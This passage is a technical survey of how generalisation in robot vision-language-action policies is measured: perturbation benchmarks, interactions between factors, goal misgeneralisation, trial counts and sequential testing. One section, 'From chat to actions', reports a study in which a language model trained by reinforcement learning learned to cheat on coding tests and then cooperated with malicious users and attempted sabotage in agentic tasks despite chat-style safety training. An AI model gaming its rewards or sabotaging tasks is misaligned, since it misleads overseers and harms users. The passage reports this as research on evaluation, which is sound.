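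The clean scores depend on the test's settings. UniVLA scored 79.0% in Chen and colleagues' clean test, but Fei and colleagues reported 95.2% for it on the unmodified tasks. Chen and colleagues stopped every rollout after 220 steps, which may have cut off slow attempts. A clean baseline therefore has to come from the same set-up as the perturbed scores. The overall score also weights all 22 perturbations equally, so the vision perturbations make up nearly half of it. A factory with good lighting and a slow network would need different weights.

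### Progress on LIBERO-Plus

The low scores of 2025 are no longer typical. Three groups reported success rates of about 80% on LIBERO-Plus in 2026 without training on its variants. *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presented a policy that first predicts a rough direction of movement and then refines it. Ma and colleagues tested a version of ABot-M0. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented JAM, a policy that also learns to predict features of future camera images during training.

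| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | Libra-VLA | ABot-M0 | JAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 97.2% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4% | 68.9% | 65.7% | 80.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 31.9% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 61.4% |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% | 92.7% | 83.9% | 71.7% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 97.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Background | 93.3% | 93.4% | 94.1% | 81.7% |
| Sensor noise | 75.8% | 86.3% | 90.2% | 94.2% |
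| Object layout | 74.2% | 77.5% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| All variants | 69.6% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 81.1% |

The figures for OpenVLA-OFT under perturbation are those quoted by Wei and colleagues, and they differ by up to about five points from those of Fei and colleagues. Yu and colleagues tested JAM on a fixed sample of 1,506 of the 10,030 variants, so its lead of about one point over ABot-M0 means little.

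The four policies score within a point of each other on the unmodified tasks. With perturbations, the newer ones score about ten points higher than OpenVLA-OFT. Much of the gain is on the two factors that used to be hardest, but even the best policy still fails in nearly 40% of rollouts from a new starting pose.

The 2026 policies also differ in ways that the bottom row doesn't show. JAM is best with a new viewpoint and worst with new wording, where Libra-VLA is 21 points ahead. An evaluator would need a test with blank or changed instructions to learn whether Libra-VLA understands the new wording or largely ignores it.

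Wei and colleagues also trained Libra-VLA on examples with LIBERO-Plus's perturbations. Its success rate then rose from 68.9% to 94.5% with new viewpoints but fell from 48.8% to 41.8% with a new starting pose. The overall score rose by less than three points, to 82.3%. As with BERT after it was retrained on HANS examples, the new scores are closer to in-distribution results, so a comparison between policies should not mix them with scores from policies trained without the perturbations.

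A design choice can affect perturbed scores more than clean ones. Yu and colleagues built another version of JAM on a model pretrained to generate video. This version had the higher success rate on unmodified LIBERO, 98.2%, but only 64.5% on LIBERO-Plus. With a new viewpoint, its success rate was 25.4%.

### One average, two profiles

An average over factors can be misleading even when the test includes the right ones. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose reasoning model, to control a simulated arm. The model looks at the camera images, reasons in text and gives the gripper's next position. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each completed task and no demonstrations. They compared the model with π0.5, which had learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task.

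| Test | π0.5 | Trained reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unmodified | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, different task in the same scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, positions of objects swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO, instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects restyled | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, average of the four | 53.3% | 62.1% |

π0.5 is far better than the reasoning model when its learned movement is still correct, but nearly useless when the task changes. A reader who saw only the averages might conclude that the reasoning model is somewhat better at everything, but neither average describes what would happen in any of the four situations.

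The ranking by average score also depends on the mixture of tests. New tasks and swapped positions make up half of the tests here. If they made up less than about 38%, still in equal numbers, π0.5 would rank first. An evaluator who knows how often each change will occur can calculate a suitable average from the separate scores, which can't be recovered from a published average.

Results on LIBERO-Plus, which mainly changes what the policy observes, would not have revealed the problem. Compared with the unmodified tasks, π0.5 lost 11.2 points and the reasoning model lost 12.2. π0.5 still scored about 85.7%, higher than any policy in the previous table, although it almost never succeeded when given a new task in a familiar scene. A good score on the seven factors LIBERO-Plus varies is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will perform when a different factor changes.

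Tang and colleagues took the figures for π0.5 from earlier papers and did not rerun it, so small differences may reflect the set-up. The set-up is unlikely to explain a gap of 57 points on changed tasks. The cause of that gap is less certain, because the two systems differ in size, pretraining and training method. The researchers suggest that imitating demonstrations and reasoning about the task lead to different kinds of generalisation, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. The reasoning model is also slow, taking about four seconds per move even on very fast hardware.

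### From chat to actions

Language models that edit files and run commands are policies too, since each command affects what they read next. The form of the interaction is one important factor for these models. A developer may test a model's behaviour with single chat questions and then deploy it as an agent that works through a long task with tools.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model's good behaviour in chat-style evaluations did not carry over to agentic tasks. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. After ordinary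 safety training with chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-style evaluations, but the misconduct persisted in agentic tasks.

The chat-style evaluations resembled the safety training, so good behaviour in them was close to an in-distribution result. Making the safety training more varied was one of the remedies that worked. The agentic tasks differed from chats in several ways at once, including length, available tools and kind of request, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered. An evaluator could find out by keeping the request the same and changing one other feature at a time, as Gao and colleagues did with the carrot and the plate.

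## Why generalisation types are hard to measure separately in policies

A test that changes one factor supports a conclusion about that factor only if the change has no other effect and the policy uses the changed input. Both conditions often fail in policies, and even when they hold, the size of a performance drop is hard to interpret.

### One change with several effects

Moving a carrot ten centimetres to the left changes both the camera image and the movement needed to pick the carrot up. If the policy fails, it may not have found the carrot in the image, or it may have found it but been unable to produce the new movement. This is why Gao and colleagues class object positions as both visual and behavioural, but that label doesn't show which problem caused the failure.

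Choosing another object would not help, because a policy can plan a new movement only if its inputs show that one is needed. Gao and colleagues point out that purely behavioural changes, such as a heavier carrot that looks the same, are always invisible in a single image. A test with a heavier carrot therefore measures how the policy reacts to an unexpected weight, rather than its ability to plan a new movement. None of their 55 perturbations on the sink tasks was purely behavioural.

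A partial control is to shift the camera so that the carrot appears in the new part of the picture while the arm still has to make the old movement. If the policy fails this test, its failure with the moved carrot is weak evidence that the new movement is the problem. If the policy passes, the new movement is the more likely cause of that failure.

Other mixtures are avoidable. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier finding that robots did worse at new kitchen countertops. A new countertop may differ in both appearance and height, so the finding doesn't show which one mattered. Xie and colleagues covered a single cabinet top with patterned paper, which changed its appearance but not its height. They varied table positions, including height, only in simulation. They also put the same paper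 on the wall behind the robot's workspace. The success rate was 91.7% without changes, 88.9% with the paper on the wall and 52.8% with the paper on the cabinet top. Since the patterns were the same, their location must explain the difference.

### Robustness through ignoring an input

A policy that never uses its instruction will pass any test that only rewords the instruction. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for OpenVLA-OFT's good scores on reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus: it understood the new wording, it relied on a few keywords, or it hardly used the instruction. Reliance on keywords was unlikely, because some rewordings replaced the keywords (a plate became a "flat surface used for holding food") and lowered scores only slightly. The blank-instruction and changed-target tests described earlier favoured the explanation that the policy hardly used the instruction.

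Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, repeated the blank-instruction test with three policies. With instructions, the policies succeeded in 85% to 99% of rollouts on every LIBERO suite. The table gives their success rates without instructions.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
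| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

The Goal suite is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. A policy that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time, which is almost exactly what OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 achieved. In the other suites, the scene usually reveals the task. The two studies' results differ on the Long suite, where Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did significantly worse without instructions. The result of such a test may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

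π0's low scores are harder to interpret. The policy may rely on its instructions, or the blank instruction may have disrupted it because it had never received one in training. Training a policy without the input avoids this ambiguity. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained only on images succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated household tasks, against 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions. Like a hypothesis-only baseline, this shows that the benchmark hardly requires the input, but not whether a policy that receives instructions uses them.

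To find out whether a policy follows its instructions, an evaluator has to change the instruction so that the correct action changes too. Fang and colleagues did this in the LIBERO-CF benchmark, which assigns 50 new but feasible tasks to LIBERO's scenes. Given the new instructions, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of rollouts and the scene's original task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

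A policy can also take the opposite shortcut and rely on the instruction's wording instead of what it sees. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which the policy GR00T-N1.6 had to choose between two objects. It always chose correctly when the instruction named a position (top or bottom), but was right only 5% of the time when the instruction named a colour and the layout differed from training. A policy that ignored the colour word would have scored about 50%. The paper's explanation is that "red" triggered a downward movement regardless of where the red object was. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) likewise describes instructions that retrieve familiar movements and override what the policy sees. Testing with a blank instruction would show that such a policy depends on its instructions, but not that it misuses them. To detect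 the misuse, the evaluator also has to move the objects while keeping the wording the same.

Fei and colleagues' blacked-out-camera test showed that some policies can do a lot with the wrist camera alone. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), which tests policies in a large set of simulated homes, found that π0.5's success fell to 20% without the outside camera and to 2% without the wrist camera. A test that moves only the outside camera therefore leaves such a policy's more important view unchanged. The evaluator should change each camera separately and then both together.

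A policy that does well without an input may still depend on it when it is present. In LIBERO-MOR, tests with missing proprioceptive information suggested that four of the seven policies made little use of it. Yet when Chen and colleagues added errors to the reported position of the gripper, every policy kept only 29% to 51% of its clean success. One of the four, CogACT, kept 70.9% on average when values were missing but 41.3% when the gripper's position was wrong, so a removal test alone would have understated its dependence on proprioception.

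### Interactions between factors

A robot in a new home may face a new viewpoint, new lighting and new furniture at once. An evaluator who has tested each change separately wants to predict the combined result. Fei and colleagues used a covariance to measure how far two changes depart from independence. Let s₀₀ be the success rate on the unmodified task, s₁₀ the rate with only the first change, s₀₁ the rate with only the second, and s₁₁ the rate with both.

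Suppose each of the four conditions has the same number of rollouts. Among the successful ones, the share that comes from the condition with both changes is s₁₁/S, where

S = s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁

The share that has the first change is (s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S, and the share that has the second is (s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S. The covariance is the joint share minus the product of the two separate shares:

Δ = s₁₁/S − (s₁₀ + s₁₁)(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S²

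Over the common denominator S², most terms cancel:

Δ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁)/S²

The denominator is positive, so Δ has the same sign as s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁. Δ is zero exactly when s₁₁ = s₁₀s₀₁/s₀₀, so that each change multiplies the success rate by the same factor whether or not the other change is present.

For example, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate is about 0.97 on unmodified tasks (s₀₀), 0.60 with a new viewpoint (s₁₀) and 0.77 with a new layout (s₀₁). If its rate with both changes (s₁₁) were 0.44, Δ would be (0.427 − 0.462)/2.78², or about −0.005, so the two changes together would do more harm than the multiplicative rule predicts.

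But multiplication is only one possible rule. Suppose that an attempt fails with both changes whenever it would fail with at least one. The prediction then depends on how far the two sets of failures overlap:

| Assumption about the failures | Predicted s₁₁ |
|---|---|
| The two changes cause different attempts to fail | 0.60 + 0.77 − 0.97 = 0.40 |
| The failures are independent | 0.60 × 0.77 / 0.97 = 0.48 |
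| The milder change causes no failures that the harder one doesn't | 0.60 |

In the first row, the assumed result of 0.44 is lower than the multiplicative prediction and higher than the additive one. The same four success rates therefore show a negative interaction on the multiplicative scale and a positive interaction on the additive scale. Anyone reporting an "interaction" has to specify which rule the result departs from.

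### Can generalisation be decomposed?

Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times on each pair drawn from six changes. They found a negative covariance for every pair and concluded that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable". The table compares the results for three of these pairs with the two predictions, using the policy's 97.1% success rate on unmodified tasks as s₀₀.

| Changes | First alone | Second alone | Both | Additive prediction | Multiplicative prediction |
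|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, lighting | 71.8% | 82.1% | 57.2% | 56.8% | 60.7% |
| Background, viewpoint | 85.8% | 57.3% | 37.7% | 46.0% | 50.6% |
| Viewpoint, starting pose | 57.3% | 39.1% | 19.1% | −0.7% | 23.1% |

All 15 pairs fall short of the multiplicative prediction, by between 3 and 13 points, and Fei and colleagues' test for independence gives p < 0.05 for 12 of them. This is good evidence that the changes do not act independently on this policy. But eight of the 15 pairs do better than the additive prediction, so the sign of their interaction is not an intrinsic property of the policy. The other seven, such as background and viewpoint, are worse than both predictions and make a stronger case for extra harm. The single-factor scores also remain informative, since they predict every pair to within 13 points. (The additive rule breaks down when both drops are large, as the impossible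 prediction in the last row shows.)

Xie and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that researchers can study factors one at a time. They compared the success rate for each pair with the rate for the harder factor alone:

(s₁₁ − harder) / harder

In simulation, 16 of 21 pairs of factors were within 6% of zero. Some pairs, such as new lighting with new distracting objects, were easier than the harder of the two factors alone. On a real robot, success was 52.8% with a new table texture, 55.6% with a new table texture and background, and 50.0% with a new table texture and new distracting objects.

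The real-robot results are weak evidence. The percentages match 19, 20 and 18 successes in 36 trials, so they differ by only one or two rollouts. The background and the distracting objects also did little harm by themselves, so the possible rules give similar predictions. If the failures were independent, success would be about 51% with the new background and 46% with the distracting objects. Thirty-six trials are too few to distinguish these figures from 52.8%.

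The simulated results have a similar weakness. Under the multiplicative rule, the success rate with both factors is lower than with the harder factor alone, by the same percentage that the milder factor removes on its own. If the milder factor removes less than 6%, the pair stays within Xie and colleagues' 6% band even though both factors reduce success. In Fei and colleagues' experiment, even the mildest change removed about 12%.

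The choice of scale doesn't explain the whole disagreement. By Xie and colleagues' measure, all 15 pairs of factors that Fei and colleagues tested are worse than the harder factor alone, by 18% to 51%. The studies used different policies, tasks and sizes of change, and Xie and colleagues trained their simulated policies in deliberately varied environments. Xie and colleagues found some pairs that don't compound for some policies, and Fei and colleagues found others that do. Neither study supports a general rule, so an evaluator who expects two changes to occur together has to test them together.

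### Testing the same starting position twice

A policy's success rates under separate and combined changes can match even when it succeeds on different attempts. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, therefore tested six policies on 400 matched configurations, each with a fixed task, starting position and set of changes. They ran every configuration with each of six changes separately, then with all six together.

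A policy's outcome can reverse in two ways when changes are combined. In an emergent failure, the policy succeeds under each change alone but fails under the combination. In a compensated success, it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under the combination. At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT had emergent failures in 13.5% of configurations and compensated successes in 13.75%. The net difference was only 0.25 points, even though more than a quarter of the outcomes had reversed.

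Another policy, VLA-JEPA, failed in 13% of rollouts that combined all six mild changes. Three quarters of these failures occurred in configurations where the policy had succeeded with each change separately, so the single-factor tests would not have revealed them.

Chance could produce some reversals, because three of the six policies choose their actions partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the experiment for those three and found that both reversal rates changed by less than 3 points. The rates are therefore repeatable, but purely random reversals would also occur at a steady rate. The results for OpenVLA-OFT are more convincing because it is not one of the three. An evaluator could separate chance from interaction in those three by running each configuration several times and comparing its success rates with and without the combination.

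Testing all six changes together also doesn't show which of them interact. Six changes form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, so a practical compromise is to test the pairs most likely to occur in use and add one test with all six changes.

### Correlations based on three models

If visual generalisation were a single ability, a policy that performs well with new colours would also tend to perform well with new viewpoints. Gao and colleagues looked for this pattern in their sink experiments. For each pair of axes, they correlated the success rates across the models, then averaged the correlations within each category.

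| Pairs of axes | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Both visual | 0.84 |
| Both semantic | −0.07 |
| Both visual and behavioural | 0.36 |
| Both semantic and behavioural | 0.87 |
| From different categories | 0.02 |

Gao and colleagues take the higher correlations within most categories as support for their scheme. They suggest that the semantic axes are an exception because these axes require different kinds of reasoning, such as recognising an object by its colour and understanding a reworded command.

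But each correlation is calculated from only three models. With three points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 in absolute value to reach p < 0.05. If two axes were unrelated and the scores were normally distributed, a correlation above 0.84 would still occur about 18% of the time. Averaging several correlations adds little evidence, because they all come from the same three models.

The highest figure, 0.87, is a single correlation, because the experiment included only two axes that were both semantic and behavioural. OpenVLA, MiniVLA and π0 succeeded in 5, 5 and 3 of ten trials on the first axis, and in 1, 2 and 0 on the second. If OpenVLA had failed its one successful trial on the second axis, the correlation would have been 0.50.

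The results therefore don't show whether the categories are real abilities or only convenient labels. A better test would need many more policies, preferably with different training data and designs. It would also have to control for overall skill, because better policies may score higher on every axis. The partial correlations that Boglioni and colleagues used for language models would help with this.

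### Severities without a common unit

Evaluators often rank factors by difficulty, for example reporting that a new viewpoint is harder than new lighting. Such a ranking depends on how far they moved the camera and how much they changed the lights, and a wide enough range could make almost any factor look like the hardest. In Xie and colleagues' simulation, the drop in success roughly doubled as the range of camera and table positions grew from 2.5 to 7.5 centimetres on either side.

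Numbered levels can hide this dependence. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tests a household policy at three levels of each change. The policy succeeded in 73.8% of unmodified rollouts. Blurring the image reduced this to 55.0%, 22.5% and 0% at the three levels, while moving the robot's base reduced it to 66.3%, 58.8% and 47.5%. The levels of the two changes aren't matched in severity, so these results don't show that the policy is more sensitive to blur than to the robot's starting position. LIBERO-MOR's three levels have the same limitation.

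Sawada and Kasahara made the levels more systematic. They divide the change in each parameter by a fixed scale for that parameter, giving u₁, u₂ and so on, and define severity as

r = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

Sawada and Kasahara use three levels of change, r = 2, 4 and 8. Their formula makes different changes to the same factor, such as turning the camera and moving it closer, more comparable. The scales for different factors come from different sources. The scale for the arm's starting position comes from the spacing of LIBERO's own starting positions, and the scale for errors in movement comes from how far the gripper strays from its path. At r = 8, the camera may swing 28 degrees to the side, or the light may become four times as bright, but the shared value of r doesn't establish that these changes are equally large in any other sense. Sawada and Kasahara left rewordings of the instruction out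 of the formula because they have no natural scale.

Another approach is to define severity by results. Fei and colleagues sorted LIBERO-Plus's tasks into five levels by how many of four policies solved them, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. This puts every factor on the same scale, but one that depends on those four policies. A policy with different weaknesses may solve level 5 tasks easily, and the levels aren't independent evidence that the original four do worse on harder tasks.

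Gao and colleagues suggested measuring distances between images, instructions or movements, but did not try it because such distances are hard to define. In the meantime, evaluators can report each change in its physical unit and plot success against it. They can then compare two policies on the same factor, for instance by how many degrees the camera can turn before success halves. To compare different factors, they can measure how much each one varies where the robot will work. If cameras in a warehouse rarely shift by more than 3 degrees but the lighting often halves, it would be sensible to test a 3-degree shift and a halving of the light. The resulting ranking of factors would apply only to that warehouse.

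### Lost ability or a wrongly learned goal

A failed rollout may mean that the policy could no longer act competently, or that it acted competently towards the wrong result. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the first a capability failure and the second goal misgeneralisation. A success rate counts both as failures without distinguishing between them.

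Langosco and colleagues' main experiment used CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, so the policy could earn the same reward by learning "get the coin" or "go to the right end". They then placed the coin at random. The policy still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

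To separate the two kinds of failure, they counted how often the character died or got stuck, and how often it reached the end without the coin. Even a policy that ignored the coin would sometimes hit it by accident, so they also calculated how often such a policy would touch an invisible coin. The trained policy missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have had some influence on its behaviour. A policy trained with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels missed it much less often.

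*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a policy trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level also learned to collect coins anywhere else in it. Training needed more variation in Langosco and colleagues' maze game, where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The policy kept relying on the corner until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large area.

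*CoinRun* (2023) warns against reading too much into a small advantage over a baseline. Its standard policy scored 3.63% above the baseline, but perhaps only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The paper also presents a method called ACE, whose policy learned to collect the coin. That policy continued to learn in the test levels, though without reward, so its result is not directly comparable with that of a policy that had not trained on them.

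Identifying the goal a policy has learned requires further tests. The CoinRun policy might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level instead of just moving right, though extra experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right". In some cases the intended goal is unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained another policy to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the evaluator meant "line" rather than "yellow", and the training data fit both.

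They also give a formal definition. Let τ be the sequence of states and actions in a rollout. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the test is low and, on average over its rollouts,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here p_agent is the probability of the rollout if the policy is pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards, and p_device is its probability under a range of policies that were not optimised for anything. The inequality holds when pursuit of a goal explains the behaviour better than these unoptimised policies do. Langosco and colleagues calculated both terms in a simple grid world, but one natural way of defining p_agent would require training a policy for every possible reward, which is impractical in larger environments.

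For robots, it is more practical to record what the policy does when it fails to do the task it was given. Fang and colleagues recorded whether the gripper touched the named object, whether the robot completed the named task and whether it completed the scene's original task. The table gives their results for 15 tasks involving objects that were previously in the background.

| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the named task | Completed the original task |
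|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 1.1% | 80.7% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 34.4% | 19.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 24.4% | 56.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT retained its skill but performed the wrong task. π0 often reached the right object but then failed to finish, which is closer to a capability failure. π0.5 did the original task three times as often as π0, so their problems were less similar than completion rates alone would suggest.

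Two interventions support the view that the policies were capable of more than they showed. Removing the original task's object from the scene doubled the average completion rate of the three policies, from 20% to 40%. Fang and colleagues also exaggerated the effect of the instruction on each movement:

a = a_blank + ω(a_instruction − a_blank)

The two terms on the right are the policy's movements without and with the instruction, and ω sets the strength of the exaggeration. Over all 50 tasks in LIBERO-CF, this exaggeration raised the share of rollouts in which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and the share in which it completed the task from 13.2% to 16.8%, with no further training. The small gain in completed tasks suggests that choosing the wrong object was only part of the problem.

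Touching an object is an imperfect sign of the policy's goal. On the 15 tasks in the table, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of rollouts and the original object in 37.1%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so π0 touched both objects in some rollouts. An evaluator can reduce the ambiguity by placing the two objects far apart and recording which one the gripper approaches first.

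## Choosing the number of trials and reporting the result

Testing factors separately takes many trials, and on a real robot somebody has to reset the scene after each one. Gao and colleagues ran more than 1,600 real trials over their two studies, but their sink experiments had only five trials per condition for each model. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) say in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that robotics studies usually have fewer than 15 trials per task.

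Suppose a policy succeeds in four of five trials. The simple margin used earlier for accuracies would give a 95% interval from 45% to 115%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval always stays between 0% and 100%:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a policy succeeds in 4 of 5 trials (p̂ = 0.8, n = 5), the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate (z = 1.96) runs from about 38% to 96%. The policy might therefore fail most of the time or almost never.

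Comparing two policies takes more trials still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly this many independent trials of each policy:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 20 |
| 80% and 60% | 80 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 |
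| 80% and 75% | 1,090 |

An evaluator would need 8 × 290 × 2 = 4,640 rollouts to detect ten-point differences like the one in the third row, both on the unmodified task and under each of seven changes to it. At five minutes each, the rollouts would take almost 390 hours.

### Sixteen combinations instead of 128

Changing one factor at a time also can't show how factors interact. If each of seven factors is either changed or unchanged, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A fractional factorial design tests a subset of these, chosen so that the separate effects can still be estimated.

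Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, describes a small case from chemistry, with four factors in eight runs instead of 16. Write +1 for one setting of a factor and −1 for the other. The experimenters ran all eight combinations of A, B and C, and set the fourth factor by the rule D = ABC. Since C² = 1,

CD = C × ABC = AB

The products AB and CD are therefore equal in every run, so an interaction between A and B looks the same in the data as one between C and D. The same is true of AC and BD, and of AD and BC.

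The same trick reduces LIBERO-Plus's seven factors to 16 combinations. The evaluator runs every combination of viewpoint, starting pose, wording and lighting, and sets the other three factors by these rules:

- background = viewpoint × pose × wording
- noise = pose × wording × lighting
- layout = viewpoint × wording × lighting

The 21 possible pairs then fall into seven groups of three. The design gives one number for each row of this table, and that number could come from any of the three interactions in that row or a mixture of them.

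| First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|
| viewpoint, pose | wording, background | noise, layout |
| viewpoint, wording | pose, background | lighting, layout |
| viewpoint, lighting | wording, layout | background, noise |
| viewpoint, background | pose, wording | lighting, noise |
| viewpoint, noise | lighting, background | pose, layout |
| viewpoint, layout | wording, lighting | pose, noise |
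| pose, lighting | wording, noise | background, layout |

Ten rollouts per combination makes 160 in total, with each factor changed in 80 and unchanged in the other 80. Testing one factor at a time with 80 rollouts per condition would take 640.

The price is that no combination contains just one or two changes. One has none, seven have three, seven have four and one has all seven. If a policy nearly always fails with three changes at once, every factor will seem to have little effect, so the individual changes should be mild. The estimates of single effects also assume that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Fei and colleagues' results give reason to expect interactions between pairs, so a larger design may be worth the cost. With 32 well-chosen combinations, only six of the 21 pairs remain confused with another pair, and with 64 none do. (All these interactions are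 departures from the additive rule, not the multiplicative one.)

An evaluator can also choose combinations during the test. Liao and colleagues first run a policy on a few random combinations, then fit a statistical model that predicts the policy's score on all the others and the uncertainty of each prediction. They use the model to choose the next trial, picking the one they expect to be most informative. They checked this method against 2,331 real trials on three tasks, with varying object position, table height and camera viewpoint. With a budget of 100 trials, it typically needed 20 to 40 fewer than random choice. Because the method may favour difficult combinations, the success rate among the chosen trials is a biased estimate of overall performance. The evaluator should report the model's average prediction instead.

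### Pairing the starting conditions

Some starting positions are harder than others, and if two policies get different ones, part of the difference between their scores is luck. Running both from the same positions removes much of this luck. Suppose two policies each make 100 attempts, with these invented results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 65 | 15 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 15 |

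Policy A succeeds at 80 of the 100 positions and policy B at 70. The 80 positions where both have the same outcome do not help decide which is better. Of the other 20, A alone succeeds at 15 and B alone at 5. If the policies were equally good, each of these 20 would be equally likely to favour A or B, and the exact McNemar test gives a probability of 0.041 for a split at least this uneven. Fisher's exact test, which treats the trials as unpaired, gives p = 0.14. At this rate of disagreement, detecting a ten-point gap takes about 155 shared positions, compared with 290 trials per policy in an unpaired design.

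*NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which language models design scientific instruments, reports the two disagreement counts with the p-value, so readers can see how few cases a result may depend on. Robotics papers could easily do the same.

Exact pairing is possible only in simulation because, as *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) points out, nobody can fully recreate the conditions of a physical trial. An evaluator can still mark object positions on the table and alternate the policies in random order, so that fading daylight or gripper wear affects both equally. Five attempts at each of ten positions give less information about new positions than one attempt at each of 50, just as repeated photographs of the same object give less information than photographs of different objects.

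### Stopping early

If an evaluator runs ten trials, checks for significance and adds ten more when the result is unclear, the overall false-alarm rate rises above 5%, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests account for repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP. The evaluator fixes a maximum number of trials in advance, and STEP spreads the permitted 5% risk over all the checks up to that maximum.

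In one experiment, a robot successfully cleaned up a spill in 80% of 50 trials with a familiar towel and mug, but in only 28% of 50 trials with new ones. Sequential tests would have detected the difference after 7 to 14 trials per condition, depending on the method and the chosen maximum number of trials. Smaller differences could not be confirmed. The policy Octo's success rate fell from 68% to 59% when the probability of distracting objects rose from 20% to 40%, but 100 trials per condition were not enough to confirm a drop. The researchers calculate that confirming it would require allowing up to about 500 trials, if those are the true rates. They warn that an inconclusive test is not evidence that the distracting objects are harmless.

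A later method, from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also accepts partial credit, such as the share of subtasks completed. It works like a series of bets that a new policy is better than an old one. The evaluator starts with X = 1 and after each pair of trials multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the size of the bet. The evaluator may adjust ξ between trials, using only earlier results. If the new policy is no better, X has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop and declare the new policy better as soon as X reaches 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight trials in which only the new policy succeeds would be enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

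On real robots, sequential tests needed 16–25% fewer trials than fixed batches of 50 per policy when trials were scored only as success or failure, and about 45% fewer with partial credit. In simulation, with batches of 200, the reductions were 25–35% and about 70%. Larger batches would have made the reductions look bigger. Partial credit measures how far a policy gets on average, and a policy that gets further may finish less often. Because a sequential test tends to stop when the observed difference happens to look large, that difference usually overstates the true one.

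### Do simulated tests predict real ones?

Simulation makes it practical to run hundreds of trials, but the results are useful only if they carry over to real robots. Researchers usually check this by running several policies in both settings and correlating the scores. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build simulated scenes from short videos of real ones and report an average correlation of 0.9 with real results. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics simulator with a video-generation model, and its scores for eight policies correlate at 0.989 with those on a real-world leaderboard.

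Simulated and real success rates can be highly correlated and still differ. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case, although the simulation preserved the comparison between policies. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a similar result for a video model that predicted the relative effects of different changes (r = 0.86) but underestimated success.

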